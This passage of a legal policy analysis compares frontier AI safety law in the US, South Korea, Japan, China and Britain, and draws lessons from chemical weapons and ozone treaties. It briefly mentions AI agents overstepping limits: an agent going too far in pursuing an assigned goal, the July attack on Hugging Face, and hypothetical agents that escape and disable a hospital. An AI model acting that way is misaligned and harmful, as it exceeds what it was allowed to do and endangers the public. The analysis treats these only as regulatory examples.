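| State law | 2025 moratorium | June 2026 draft | July 2026, section 9 | November 2026 outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's safety framework | Blocked | Blocked | Probably blocked | Stands if more protective |
| AB 2013's training-data summary | Blocked | Probably blocked | Probably stands | Probably stands |
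| Chatbot rules for minors | Blocked | Disputed | Stands | Stands |
| New duty of care for frontier developers | Blocked | Blocked | Unclear | Probably stands |
| Ordinary negligence suits | Stand | Stand | Stand | Stand |

### The case for one rule

Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the June draft, warned that America could "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through fifty different state laws, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. BSA and ITI, two software and technology trade groups, also supported the draft. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, another trade group, says inconsistent rules burden small businesses most and may drive some services out of a state. He cites online safety laws, some of which require age checks while restricting the personal data companies need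 to do them.

CCIA's chief economist estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's assumptions. About $561 billion of it, or 94%, is extra tax revenue the economist expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence about the few that concern frontier safety.

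State laws differ little for the few developers they cover, because New York and Illinois copied most of California's wording. Small businesses fall below the thresholds. Even if ten states each required a separate $5 million audit, the total would be 0.25% of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion. Ten audits done one after another before each release would be a more serious burden because of the delay.

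Bullock makes a better argument for federal law. In Illinois, AI companies will pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient, and the state has little capacity to police them. The Commerce Department could license auditors and write conflict-of-interest rules. But a federal floor would allow all of this too. The ceiling came from a bipartisan deal in which Obernolte accepted real duties and Trahan accepted preemption. Bullock considered the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its preemption made it harmful overall.

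### The case for leaving states free

He worried most about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029. States have passed AI laws far more easily than Congress, and a ceiling could freeze the rules of 2026 while models became more dangerous. Fiefia makes the same point in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." The objection is stronger against section 9, which has no expiry date.

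Fiefia also calls the states "laboratories of democracy", and the federal texts support this description. Bullock found some of the June draft's transparency provisions nearly identical to SB 53's, so Congress was borrowing from a state experiment that the draft's own clause would have ended. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud with the states, which is close to the division in section 9. Butler would have Congress match the strongest state protections and leave genuine contradictions to ordinary conflict preemption.

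Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the June draft, predicting that the industry would "weaponize" the clause in court. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the consumer group Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, also objected. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue.

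### After the November elections

Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in January 2027, by Lau and colleagues' count. That makes a ceiling less likely but does not guarantee a floor. A bill usually needs 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to support a floor. President Trump could also veto it, since it would leave in place the state laws that his March recommendations asked Congress to remove. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Obernolte had not signed on to Trahan's changes by 1 December.

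Trahan has published only an outline of her revision, so people outside the negotiations cannot check how it defines "more protective" or when the federal duties would start. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act and the Senate negotiators also had not published bill text when they described their plans. States may act before Congress does. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have won full control of six more state governments, and Fiefia, who has been elected to the Utah Senate, plans to reintroduce his bill in the coming session.

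## Safety duties inside laws meant to promote AI: South Korea, Japan, China and the United Kingdom

In South Korea and Japan, the statute that deals with AI safety is also meant to promote the AI industry. Its first article is a purpose clause, which states the law's aims. Like the findings in SB 53, this clause creates no duty of its own, but it influences how courts and officials read the duties that follow.

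Suppose a law requires developers to report "serious" incidents within 72 hours, and a model disables a hospital's appointment system for a day without harming any patient. A judge has good reason to call the incident serious if the law's only stated aim is to protect the public, but if its first stated aim is to build a competitive industry, the company can argue that legislators wanted reports only of worse incidents. The stated aim doesn't affect the 72-hour deadline, because a number leaves little to interpret.

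Purpose clauses may matter more to officials than to judges, since officials choose which breaches to pursue. In *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968), Britain's House of Lords held that a minister must use a discretionary power to further the aims of the act that grants it. Under that rule, an official who ignores a breach to protect an industry would find that decision easier to defend in court if the act's aims include growth than if it aims only at safety.

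### How South Korea's ministry reads its act

Article 1 of South Korea's AI Basic Act begins with human rights and dignity, moves on to quality of life and ends with "strengthening national competitiveness". This wording comes from *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

The Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the act, stresses the last of these aims. Kim Kyeong-man, its deputy minister for AI policy, told reporters in January 2026 that more than 80% of the provisions promote industry, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부 "AI기본법, 위험 대비 제도일 뿐…과도 규제 아냐"* (2026). In the list of articles published in English under the name of the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), 17 of the 46 articles (37%) are in the chapter on developing AI technology and industry. Kim's figure is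 right only if most of the articles on general principles, committees and administration also count as promotion.

The ministry's emphasis shows in how it interprets "high-impact AI". The act defines the term as systems that could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in sensitive fields such as health care, hiring and lending. The definition does not mention human involvement, but Kim said that a system qualifies only if it works with no human intervention, which excludes software that recommends job applicants to a manager. The only likely example he could give at present was highly automated vehicles.

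The ministry's guidelines are less lenient. Eichen explains in *A Window into South Korea’s AI Basic Act* that substantive review by a person with proper authority usually takes a system out of the category, but a merely formal approval does not. A different test applies to medical devices. The guidelines do not bind courts, so a judge who gave more weight to the first words of Article 1 could read the definition more broadly than the ministry.

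### Article 32 and its three conditions

Article 32 sets the act's safety duty for the most capable models, which the ministry calls high-performance AI. A developer must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the model's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the minister. *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), a filing by BSA, a software trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, summarizes the duty to mitigate without the qualifiers "reasonable" or "proportionate".

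According to Eichen, the guidelines call for a risk assessment by people independent of the development, business and marketing teams. The developer must repeat the assessment after putting its safeguards in place, to confirm that they work. It must send the ministry its documents within three months of determining whether a model is covered. As written, this is more demanding than SB 53, which requires no independent assessment.

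The enforcement decree, which fills in the details of the act, decides which models count. A model must meet three conditions:

1. Its training took at least 10^26 operations in total.
2. It uses the most advanced AI technology.
3. It could have a widespread and significant impact on life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

A model falls under Article 32 only if it meets all the conditions. BSA, Eichen and Digital Today describe them this way, although BSA also writes at one point as if compute alone were enough. The Ministry of Science and ICT had announced the approach in its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The ministry took the figure of 10^26 from overseas practice, citing the United States, and planned to add risk factors for models above that figure.

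Unlike SB 53, the law has no revenue test, so a laboratory with no sales would have to meet the full duties. But the second condition narrows the law over time, because a model that was among the most advanced in 2026 may no longer be so in 2028, even if it is just as dangerous and millions of people still use it.

Fine-tuning can also bring a model within Article 32. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, and a second company uses another 2 × 10^25 to adapt it, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^26. If the adaptation is a "substantial modification" and the other two conditions are met, the second company owes the full set of duties and the original developer owes none. BSA objects that the second company would have to assess risks from a training process it never saw. The objection is fair, but BSA's proposal to limit the second company's duties to the risks of its own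 changes would leave nobody responsible under Article 32 for the original training.

### Whether any model qualifies

In January 2026 Kim said that no AI in South Korea or abroad met the standard. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung wrote in a social media post, quoted in ZDNet Korea's *글로벌진출 위해 AI신뢰 갖춰야...정부, 기업 지원하겠다* (2026), that the duty was there in case superintelligent AI suddenly arrived, and that no such AI, at around 10^26 operations, existed yet.

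Ryu's claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates, which put three models from 2025 above that figure. Kim's broader claim could still have been right if the ministry thought those models were no longer the most advanced or did not pose a wide enough risk. In that case, the models were excluded from the law by the second and third conditions, which depend on judgement, rather than by the compute figure.

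The ministry's answer is also out of date. *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지”* (박, 2026) notes that by September commentators were calling OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the first example of artificial general intelligence. It would be hard to argue that such a model fails the second condition, using the most advanced technology. The July attack on Hugging Face is evidence that at least the models involved meet the third. Outsiders can't confirm the first without knowing how much computation OpenAI used. At least one current model probably meets all three conditions, but developers make the first assessment, and a developer that finds its own model's risks too limited has no reason to file anything.

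### Incident reports within 24 hours

In the summer of 2026, the ministry circulated a draft notice that would make the reporting rules binding. A developer would have to report a safety incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. A second report, on the developer's initial response, would be due within seven days of the first. A final report, with the cause and a plan to prevent a recurrence, would be due within 15 days of the first. New York, by comparison, allows 72 hours to report an ordinary incident.

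The draft defines an incident as a case where a malfunction "or a similar cause" harms someone's life, body or fundamental rights, or seriously harms public safety. Fundamental rights under South Korea's constitution include privacy and property, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face could be reportable even though nobody was hurt, if it affected people in South Korea and the model met the three conditions. OpenAI might argue that an agent has not malfunctioned when it goes too far in pursuing an assigned goal.

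BSA wants the ministry to limit reports to harms such as death, serious injury and major property damage, and to start the reporting deadline only when a company has confirmed an incident. It warns that vague definitions would send officials too many trivial reports, and that companies might assess fewer risks to have less to report. Limiting the harms covered would address most of that concern. Starting the deadline at confirmation would give companies a reason to investigate slowly, because a company that took three weeks to confirm an incident would still have a day to report it.

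### Small fines and a long grace period

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,300. That is about a fiftieth of the most that SB 53 allows for one violation, and 0.0001% of annual sales for a company with $20 billion in revenue. According to Cooley, a company can be fined for failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a local representative, or disobeying a corrective order. Breaching Article 32 is not on that list, so the ministry would first have to order the developer to comply, and could fine it only if it refused.

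The ministry has also suspended fines for at least a year from 22 January 2026, when the act took effect. It may extend the period depending on international standards and market conditions, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Developers' legal duties still apply during the suspension, but the ministry decides when fines begin. EU legislators, by contrast, wrote their delay into the AI Act with an end date.

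The ministry can still investigate and fine in exceptional cases, such as deaths or grave violations of human rights, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부, AI기본법 시행 임박…"AI 산업 진흥·신뢰 우선"* (2026). Eichen notes that it can also issue corrective orders during the grace period, and Cooley notes that it can suspend a service that threatens safety. A suspension would cost a large developer far more than the fine. But officials must first find the danger, and the ministry has almost entirely given up routine investigations.

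### The ministry's defence and its critics

The ministry argues that a country behind the leaders has too much to lose by slowing down. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon wrote in September that a leading country adjusting its pace is in a different position from one that must catch up and create new markets at the same time. He wants an accelerator for research and brakes that work. Ryu argues, more practically, that South Korean companies will need safety expertise to sell abroad, whatever the law at home requires. Ryu has also promised that South Korea will not apply any rule before other countries do.

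In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, Min (2025) argued that the ministry's September 2025 draft decree neutralised the act by delaying its consequences and shrinking its reach. Min called the result "largely an empty shell". According to Min, the ministry's own documents describe the grace period as having an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The final decree kept both the delay and the narrower reach. In *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, Lee (2026) proposes ending the grace period, phasing in enforcement and raising the fines.

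Industry makes nearly the opposite complaint. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, criticises compute thresholds as blunt and objects to reporting duties that regulate process instead of performance. Lee cites a survey in which 98% of 101 local AI start-ups said they were not ready to comply. The start-ups are mainly worried about the labelling and high-impact rules, since hardly any of them could afford a training run of 10^26 operations.

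Both complaints can be right, because they concern different parts of the act. Min's is the stronger one for frontier models. Article 32 is among the firmest duties in this comparison, yet the ministry said at the start that it applied to nobody. The government's budget also supports Min's complaint. It plans to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure next year and less than 30 billion won on safety and trust, as 박 (2026) reported in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*.

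Legislators have since changed the promotional half of the act. An amendment promulgated on 20 January 2026 took effect partly that week and partly in July, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). It added articles on research institutes and on help with the cost of using AI. Members of the National Assembly then introduced nine more amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August, which 안 (2026) surveys in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. Some would relax the labelling rules. The most important bill for frontier models, introduced by Kim Sung-won of the conservative People Power Party, would let the state designate models that gravely threaten national security or public safety. If the bill tied designation to Article 32, developers could no longer decide for themselves that the article did not apply.

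On 6 November, the presidential committee on AI strategy decided that ministries should amend existing laws before writing new ones, and clarify companies' duties instead of adding to them. It made an exception for misuse that endangers life or basic rights and that existing law cannot handle, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. Kim Sung-won's bill would have to fit that exception to win the government's support.

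### Japan's duty to cooperate

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no coverage threshold, no required safety framework and no fines. Under Article 7, companies that develop or use AI in their business must *endeavour* to make their operations more efficient and to create new industries through the active use of AI. They must also *cooperate* with measures that national and local governments take under the act.

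The first of these requires a company to try to use more AI, and a company could breach it only by making no attempt at all. It does not require the company to try to make a model safe. The act addresses safety through its basic principles, which mention the dangers of misuse and call for transparency, and through government guidelines that companies may follow or ignore.

The duty to cooperate is worded more firmly. If the government asked a developer for its test results as part of an inquiry under the act, a flat refusal would arguably break the law. But the act sets no penalty for refusing. It also does not specify how much a company must hand over, so a developer could send a two-page summary and claim to have cooperated.

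The Japanese government can investigate and apply pressure. Article 16 directs it to analyse cases in which improper use of AI has infringed people's rights, and to give companies guidance and advice based on its findings. Japanese officials have long relied on such guidance, and companies usually follow it, partly because they will need the same officials' goodwill later. But Japan's Administrative Procedure Act forbids officials to treat a company worse for declining to follow guidance. The government can still publish its findings, and a bank or a ministry might drop a supplier named in them.

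Japan's method of making requests suits cases where the public can see the harm. In January 2026, after users made sexual images of real people with xAI's Grok, the Japanese government asked X, which hosts Grok, to improve its safeguards. Requests would work less well for a frontier model inside a laboratory, because officials can't ask about a dangerous test they don't know is happening. Foreign developers with few ties to Japanese officials also have less reason to comply.

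### What China changed between April and July 2023

The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on generative AI in April 2023. It issued the final text with six other agencies that July, after companies and researchers had complained during the consultation about the burden. Comparing the two versions shows which duties the government relaxed.

| Subject | April 2023 draft | Final measures, July 2023 |
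|---|---|---|
| Services not offered to the public | No express exclusion | Expressly outside the measures |
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Provider must be able to guarantee its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Security assessment before launch | All covered services | Services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people |
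| Illegal output | Retrain within three months to stop it recurring | Stop it promptly, correct the model and report |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan where other laws set no penalty | No separate fine; penalties under other laws |

Suppose a chatbot invents a dose for a medicine. Under China's draft measures, the provider would have been in breach as soon as the false answer appeared, because the text required accurate output, which no language model can guarantee. Under the final measures, the authorities would have to show that the provider had not taken effective steps to improve accuracy. The change replaced a duty to achieve a result with a duty to take steps towards it. California's legislators later made a similar change to SB 1047.

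The stated purposes became more protective even though the duties became lighter. Article 1 of the draft aimed at the "healthy development" of generative AI and its orderly use. The final version kept that aim and added national security, the public interest and the rights of citizens, so reading Article 1 alone would wrongly suggest that the duties had become stricter. A new Article 3 states the compromise openly. It gives development and security equal weight and provides for "inclusive and prudent" supervision.

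The changes left the political controls in place. Providers must still uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites people to overthrow the state. In practice, most public chatbots need a security assessment and a registration before launch, so Chinese officials can block a release. No American regulator has that power under a frontier safety law. Chinese officials use it mainly to control the content a model produces. A model that passes could still be capable of helping someone design a pathogen, unless the assessors also check for that.

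China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. A new article commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to strengthening ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article imposes no new AI safety duty on developers, although the amendment also raised some general cybersecurity fines, to as much as 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the most serious cases.

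China still has no general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but in its 2025 plan it referred only to advancing legislation on the healthy development of AI. Until such a law exists, the generative AI measures do not apply to a Chinese laboratory that trains a frontier model and keeps it in-house.

### Britain's growth duty and its missing bill

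The United Kingdom has no frontier AI statute, so it has no purpose clause for frontier AI. In July 2024 the government said it would seek to place requirements on those developing the most powerful models, but it has not introduced a bill. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, relies on agreements with developers for access to them and has no legal power to demand it.

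Under section 108 of Britain's Deregulation Act 2015, many regulators must "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth". In particular, they must consider whether their action is needed and proportionate. The duty applies to regulators and gives companies no exemption. Under the government's guidance, it does not excuse breaches of other laws.

"Have regard to" means the regulator must consider growth seriously but need not put it first. Suppose an inspector could deal with a dangerous AI-controlled machine either by banning it for six months or by requiring a £50,000 guard that removes the same risk. The growth duty favours the guard, but if only the ban would work, the regulator can impose it, provided it has considered the economic effect and can explain its decision. A regulator that never considered growth might lose in court even if the ban was sensible, so the duty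 probably makes cautious agencies a little slower to act.

The growth duty currently changes little for frontier models, because no regulator is responsible for supervising them. The health and safety, medicines and communications regulators each deal with AI in their own fields. If Parliament created a frontier regulator and the government applied section 108 to it, the duty would affect every decision it made about a risky release.

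In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, though it can only make recommendations. A single regulator would close the gap between agencies, but the bill would still have to specify how strict the regulator's standard is and whether its aims include growth.

### What a developer must do tomorrow

The table lists the duties that the AI laws described above would place on a developer that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and opened it to the public in all four countries in December 2026. General laws on negligence, crime and personal data would also apply in each country, but the table leaves them out.

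| Country | What the developer must do | What happens if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Tell users that they are dealing with AI and label the output; if the model meets all three conditions, assess and mitigate its risks, monitor incidents and submit the results | A corrective or suspension order, then a fine of up to 30 million won, which the ministry has mostly suspended |
| Japan | Cooperate with government measures | Guidance and bad publicity |
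| China | Pass a security assessment, register, control illegal content and label the output | No lawful launch; orders, suspension and fines under other laws |
| United Kingdom | Nothing specific to frontier models | No AI-specific penalty |

Of the four countries, only China legally requires developers to satisfy officials before they launch. South Korea has the only law of the four aimed at the severe risks of frontier models, but developers there can launch before submitting their documents.

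The ranking changes if only the developer's own staff use the model. China's measures no longer apply. South Korea's duties probably don't either, since Eichen reports that a developer under the act is someone who develops *and provides* AI. Japan's duty to cooperate may remain, but it requires nothing until the government asks. In Britain, section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to run their business so that, as far as is reasonably practicable, it does not endanger the health or safety of people they don't employ. The wording applies whether or not the employer sells anything. The section is untested on AI models, and an inspector would have to show a real risk to health or safety. But a British laboratory whose unreleased agents could escape and disable a hospital may already owe a stricter duty under that act than under any of the AI laws in the table.

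## How earlier treaties balanced safety and industry, and what national laws did with them

Almost every binding AI safety duty comes from a single state or the EU, so a developer can object that the duty does not bind some of its foreign rivals. A treaty weakens this objection because the rivals' governments accept the same duty. No treaty in force sets a shared safety duty for frontier AI, but governments have made comparable bargains over chemical weapons, the ozone layer and nuclear power. A fourth treaty, on AI and human rights, still needs ratifications.

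### How a treaty duty reaches a company

These treaties bind states, and each state passes the duty on to companies through an implementing law. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires every member to ban people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids the state to do, and to make breaches a crime. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty's inspections, publishes the text as *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

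If a British plant makes 40 tonnes a year of phosgene, a gas used to make plastics and used as a weapon in the First World War, the treaty requires Britain to declare the plant. The Chemical Weapons Act 1996 lets ministers demand the facts from its owner. *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), the UK government's guide to the annual form, puts the threshold at 30 tonnes across the entire site. A manager who ignores the form breaks British law. If ministers had never asked for the facts, Britain would breach the treaty, but the manager would have done nothing illegal.

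National courts can also narrow the duty. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), a Pennsylvania woman spread toxic chemicals on the door handle and letterbox of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Prosecutors charged her under the American implementing law, which copies the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon almost word for word. The Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly meant the law to cover such a local crime.

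A treaty answers the objection that safety rules make a country's industry less competitive only to the extent that it checks whether members carry it out and deals with countries that haven't joined. Suppose an outside audit delays each new AI model by two months. If only country A requires the audit, its developers lose two months to developers in B and C. If A and B join a treaty that requires it, their developers are level with each other but still two months behind those in C. If B then passes a weak implementing law, or never enforces a strong one, A's developers fall behind B's again.

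### Chemical weapons: a complete ban with thresholds for paperwork

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans its 193 members from ever developing, producing, keeping or using chemical weapons. Under Article II, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or research, and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. A drum of phosgene bound for a plastics factory is therefore legal, but it would be a weapon if its owner intended to gas a crowd with it. A company with no use for phosgene would also struggle to justify holding fifty drums, because the quantity must fit a permitted purpose.

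A ban defined by purpose stays up to date when somebody invents a new poison. In 2018, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. The treaty's lists did not name the Novichok agents until June 2020, but the ban covered them already. SB 53's closed list of causes works the other way, since a new kind of disaster stays outside the law until legislators add it.

The lists, called schedules, determine which plants must file declarations and accept routine inspections. The UK government (2016) tells companies that the schedules roughly reflect how widely industry uses a chemical and how relevant it is to chemical warfare. India's national authority for the convention, NACWC, publishes the inspection thresholds, which it says are generally ten times the declaration thresholds.

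| Chemicals | Declare above (per year) | Routine inspection above (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, the incapacitating agent BZ | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, ingredients for weapons | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3, such as phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

Schedule 1, which includes sarin and other chemicals with almost no commercial use, has far tighter limits. According to vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, a copy of the American rules, every declared Schedule 1 facility is subject to routine inspection. The treaty also covers large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, because their equipment could be used to make weapons.

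These thresholds exempt small plants from paperwork and inspections, but they don't limit the ban. A plant that makes 29 tonnes of phosgene a year doesn't have to declare it, but its owner commits a crime by supplying even one kilogram for an attack. SB 53, by contrast, places no duties on a developer whose models all fall below 10^26 operations, however dangerous those models are.

Governments also protected industry from too many inspections. FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a copy of the Schedule 3 rules from the Federation of American Scientists, gives a formula for the most inspections a country can receive each year at its Schedule 3 plants and its plants for unlisted organic chemicals combined:

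maximum inspections = 3 + 5% of declared sites, or 20 if that is lower

A country with 100 declared sites can receive up to eight inspections a year, and one with 340 can receive up to twenty. Twenty is the maximum, so in a country with 1,000 sites, inspectors would reach each site at most once every fifty years on average. A Schedule 3 inspection can last no more than 24 hours unless the country agrees to extend it, and the country gets at least 120 hours' notice.

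Articles VI and XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention require members to apply the treaty in a way that "avoids hampering the economic or technological development" of members. This wording resembles the purpose clauses in South Korea's AI Basic Act, but it has less effect because the ban itself isn't qualified by words like "reasonable" or "proportionate", so members can't cite economic benefit to justify an exception.

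### What Congress did in 1998

The United States ratified the convention in April 1997 but took another eighteen months to enact a law implementing it. President Clinton signed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act on 21 October 1998 as part of a $500 billion spending package, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Congress Finally Approves CWC Implementation Measures* (1998). American companies filed their first declarations only in 2000, when international inspectors had already been visiting chemical plants in Europe and Japan. The act also contained three limits that weakened the treaty's inspections in the United States.

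The most serious limit concerns challenge inspections, which any member that suspects a breach can request anywhere in another member's territory. Under Article IX, the inspected country may shield secrets unrelated to the treaty, but it cannot refuse the visit. Only the organisation's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection, by a three-quarters majority of all its members (31 votes) within twelve hours. Under the American act, in the official text on GovInfo, the President "may deny a request to inspect any facility" in the United States if the inspection may threaten national security. Under international law, a state cannot excuse a breach of a treaty by citing its own statute, so a president who refused a valid request would comply with American law but put the country in breach of the convention.

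The act also forbids anyone to send a sample taken during an inspection to a laboratory outside the United States. The treaty's general rules let inspectors send samples to outside laboratories when they think it necessary, and require at least two laboratories to analyse them. For Schedule 3 plants, however, samples may leave the site only if the inspected country agrees, so there the act only refuses in advance what the treaty already lets the United States refuse. Companies had reason to worry that a foreign laboratory could learn a valuable recipe from a few grams of product. But a country that suspects the United States of cheating has little reason to trust a result from a laboratory under American jurisdiction, even one the organisation has approved.

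Mixtures are the subject of the third limit. The treaty generally exempts mixtures with a low concentration of a Schedule 3 chemical, unless the chemical's weight and the ease of recovering it create a risk, and it left the exact percentage to later guidelines. Congress did not wait for them. The act frees companies from declarations and routine inspections if a mixture contains less than 80% of a Schedule 3 chemical or less than 10% of a Schedule 2 chemical. In 2000 the treaty's members agreed on 30% for Schedule 3. (They took until 2009 to settle the limits for the most toxic part of Schedule 2, in a decision that OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2013) incorporates.)

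Suppose a plant makes 1,000 tonnes a year of a solution that is 60% triethanolamine, which is used in detergents and to make a mustard agent. That amounts to 600 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical, three times the inspection threshold. A country that follows the 30% guideline would declare the plant, but the 1998 act would not require an American company to report it.

### The industry's part and the effect on other states

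The main American chemical trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, helped negotiators design the treaty's inspections and lobbied the Senate to ratify it, partly to keep American companies competitive. The convention restricts trade with non-members. Exports of Schedule 2 chemicals to them had to stop in 2000, and exports of Schedule 3 chemicals require a certificate from the receiving government that the chemicals are for permitted purposes and will not be passed on. The association warned that American companies could lose as much as $600 million a year in exports if the United States did not ratify.

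Companies wanted protection for trade secrets, and much of the act provides it without weakening inspections. A company whose secrets leak through an inspection can seek compensation from the American government. Officials from the environmental and workplace safety agencies may not accompany the inspectors, so a visit about chemical weapons can't turn into an inspection under other laws. The President's power to refuse a visit goes well beyond what companies would need, and its stated ground is national security.

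Congress could apply the first of these protections to AI audits by giving developers a right to compensation if an auditor leaks their model weights, instead of a right to deny the auditor access to them.

*Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, published in Issues in Science and Technology before the act passed, warned that other countries would "surely exploit these loopholes" by refusing American requests for inspections or keeping samples at home. The warning is plausible but hard to test, because no country is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect. Governments may see little point in a request that the other side could reject by citing the American example. They may also be reluctant to accuse each other so openly, or prefer to rely on their own intelligence.

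### The ozone treaty and its exemptions

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It caps each country's production and consumption and lowers the caps to zero by fixed dates. It includes exemptions of a kind familiar to legislators worried about industry, but the members made them narrow and temporary.

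A use qualifies for an *essential-use* exemption only if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society. It must also have no "technically and economically feasible" alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment. Unlike perfume sprays, asthma inhalers qualified for years, because patients needed them and manufacturers had to develop and test new propellants.

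Methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in soil and stored food, has its own *critical-use* exemption. Developed countries had to stop producing and importing the gas by 2005. Since then, a government seeking an exemption must show that growers have no feasible alternative and that going without it would cause a significant market disruption. The government must also show that users have taken all feasible steps to reduce use and emissions, that existing stocks are too small, and that research on alternatives is under way.

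The rule does not specify how large a loss an alternative can cause and still be "economically feasible". Suppose a strawberry grower earns $10,000 per hectare with methyl bromide and $7,000 with the best alternative. The alternative works, but a grower who has borrowed against the higher figure may go bankrupt, while an official could point out that the farm still makes a profit. Several parties take part in the decision, with the national government applying, a committee of experts examining the case, and the treaty's members deciding together. Under the FRONTIER Act's benefits test, by contrast, the verifier that judges a model's benefits is a company hired by the developer.

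The United States was the largest applicant, and California's strawberry growers were among the main users. The US baseline was its 1991 consumption of about 25,500 tonnes.

| Year | Critical uses approved for the United States (tonnes) | Share of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,553 | 37% |
| 2008 | 5,356 | 21% |
| 2010 | 3,233 | 13% |
| 2013 | 562 | 2% |
| 2016 | 235 | 1% |

In 2005, the first year of the ban, the US exemption exceeded the previous year's 30% cap, although the treaty's members required the United States to take the excess from existing stocks. By 2016 the exemption had almost disappeared, and the United States received none for 2017. Growers had to justify their needs repeatedly and publicly to experts who knew what farmers elsewhere were using instead.

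Another exemption shows how much the renewals mattered. The protocol exempts methyl bromide used for quarantine and for treating goods just before shipment, with no yearly application and no end date, and the world still uses roughly 10,000 tonnes a year for these purposes. Some of this use is harder to replace because an importing country may require the gas, but users also face much less pressure to look for a substitute. Most exemptions in AI statutes, such as SB 53's for lawful federal activity, also have no end date.

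### Later dates for poorer countries, and what they did to American law

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries about ten more years for most substances. They had to end CFC production and use by 2010 instead of 1996, and methyl bromide by 2015 instead of 2005. Richer members paid into a fund that covered the extra costs of switching. The delay made the treaty acceptable to countries that had caused little of the damage, but it also gave some of their companies a temporary advantage.

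American strawberry growers complained that they would lose methyl bromide before their competitors in Mexico. Under the Clean Air Act, the United States had planned to end production of the gas in 2001, four years before the treaty's deadline, while Mexican growers could use it until 2015. In October 1998, Congress moved the American date to 2005 in the same spending package that contained the chemical weapons act. The treaty helped to loosen a national law because legislators could present its later deadline as the international standard.

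The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued in court that the American government had allowed more methyl bromide than the members' yearly limits permitted. A federal appeals court held in 2006 that the members' decisions were not law that judges could enforce. An AI treaty that left its compute thresholds to later decisions could have the same problem, unless each country's implementing law made those decisions binding.

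The protocol's strictest rules covered trade with non-members. Members had to ban CFC imports from them from 1990 and CFC exports to them from 1993. Other rules restricted trade in products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it met the same controls as members. A country that stayed out to win business would therefore have lost suppliers and customers among the members. The trade rules, the fund and the arrival of profitable substitutes all helped persuade the UN's member states to join, and eventually every one did.

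### Nuclear safety and the price of a shutdown

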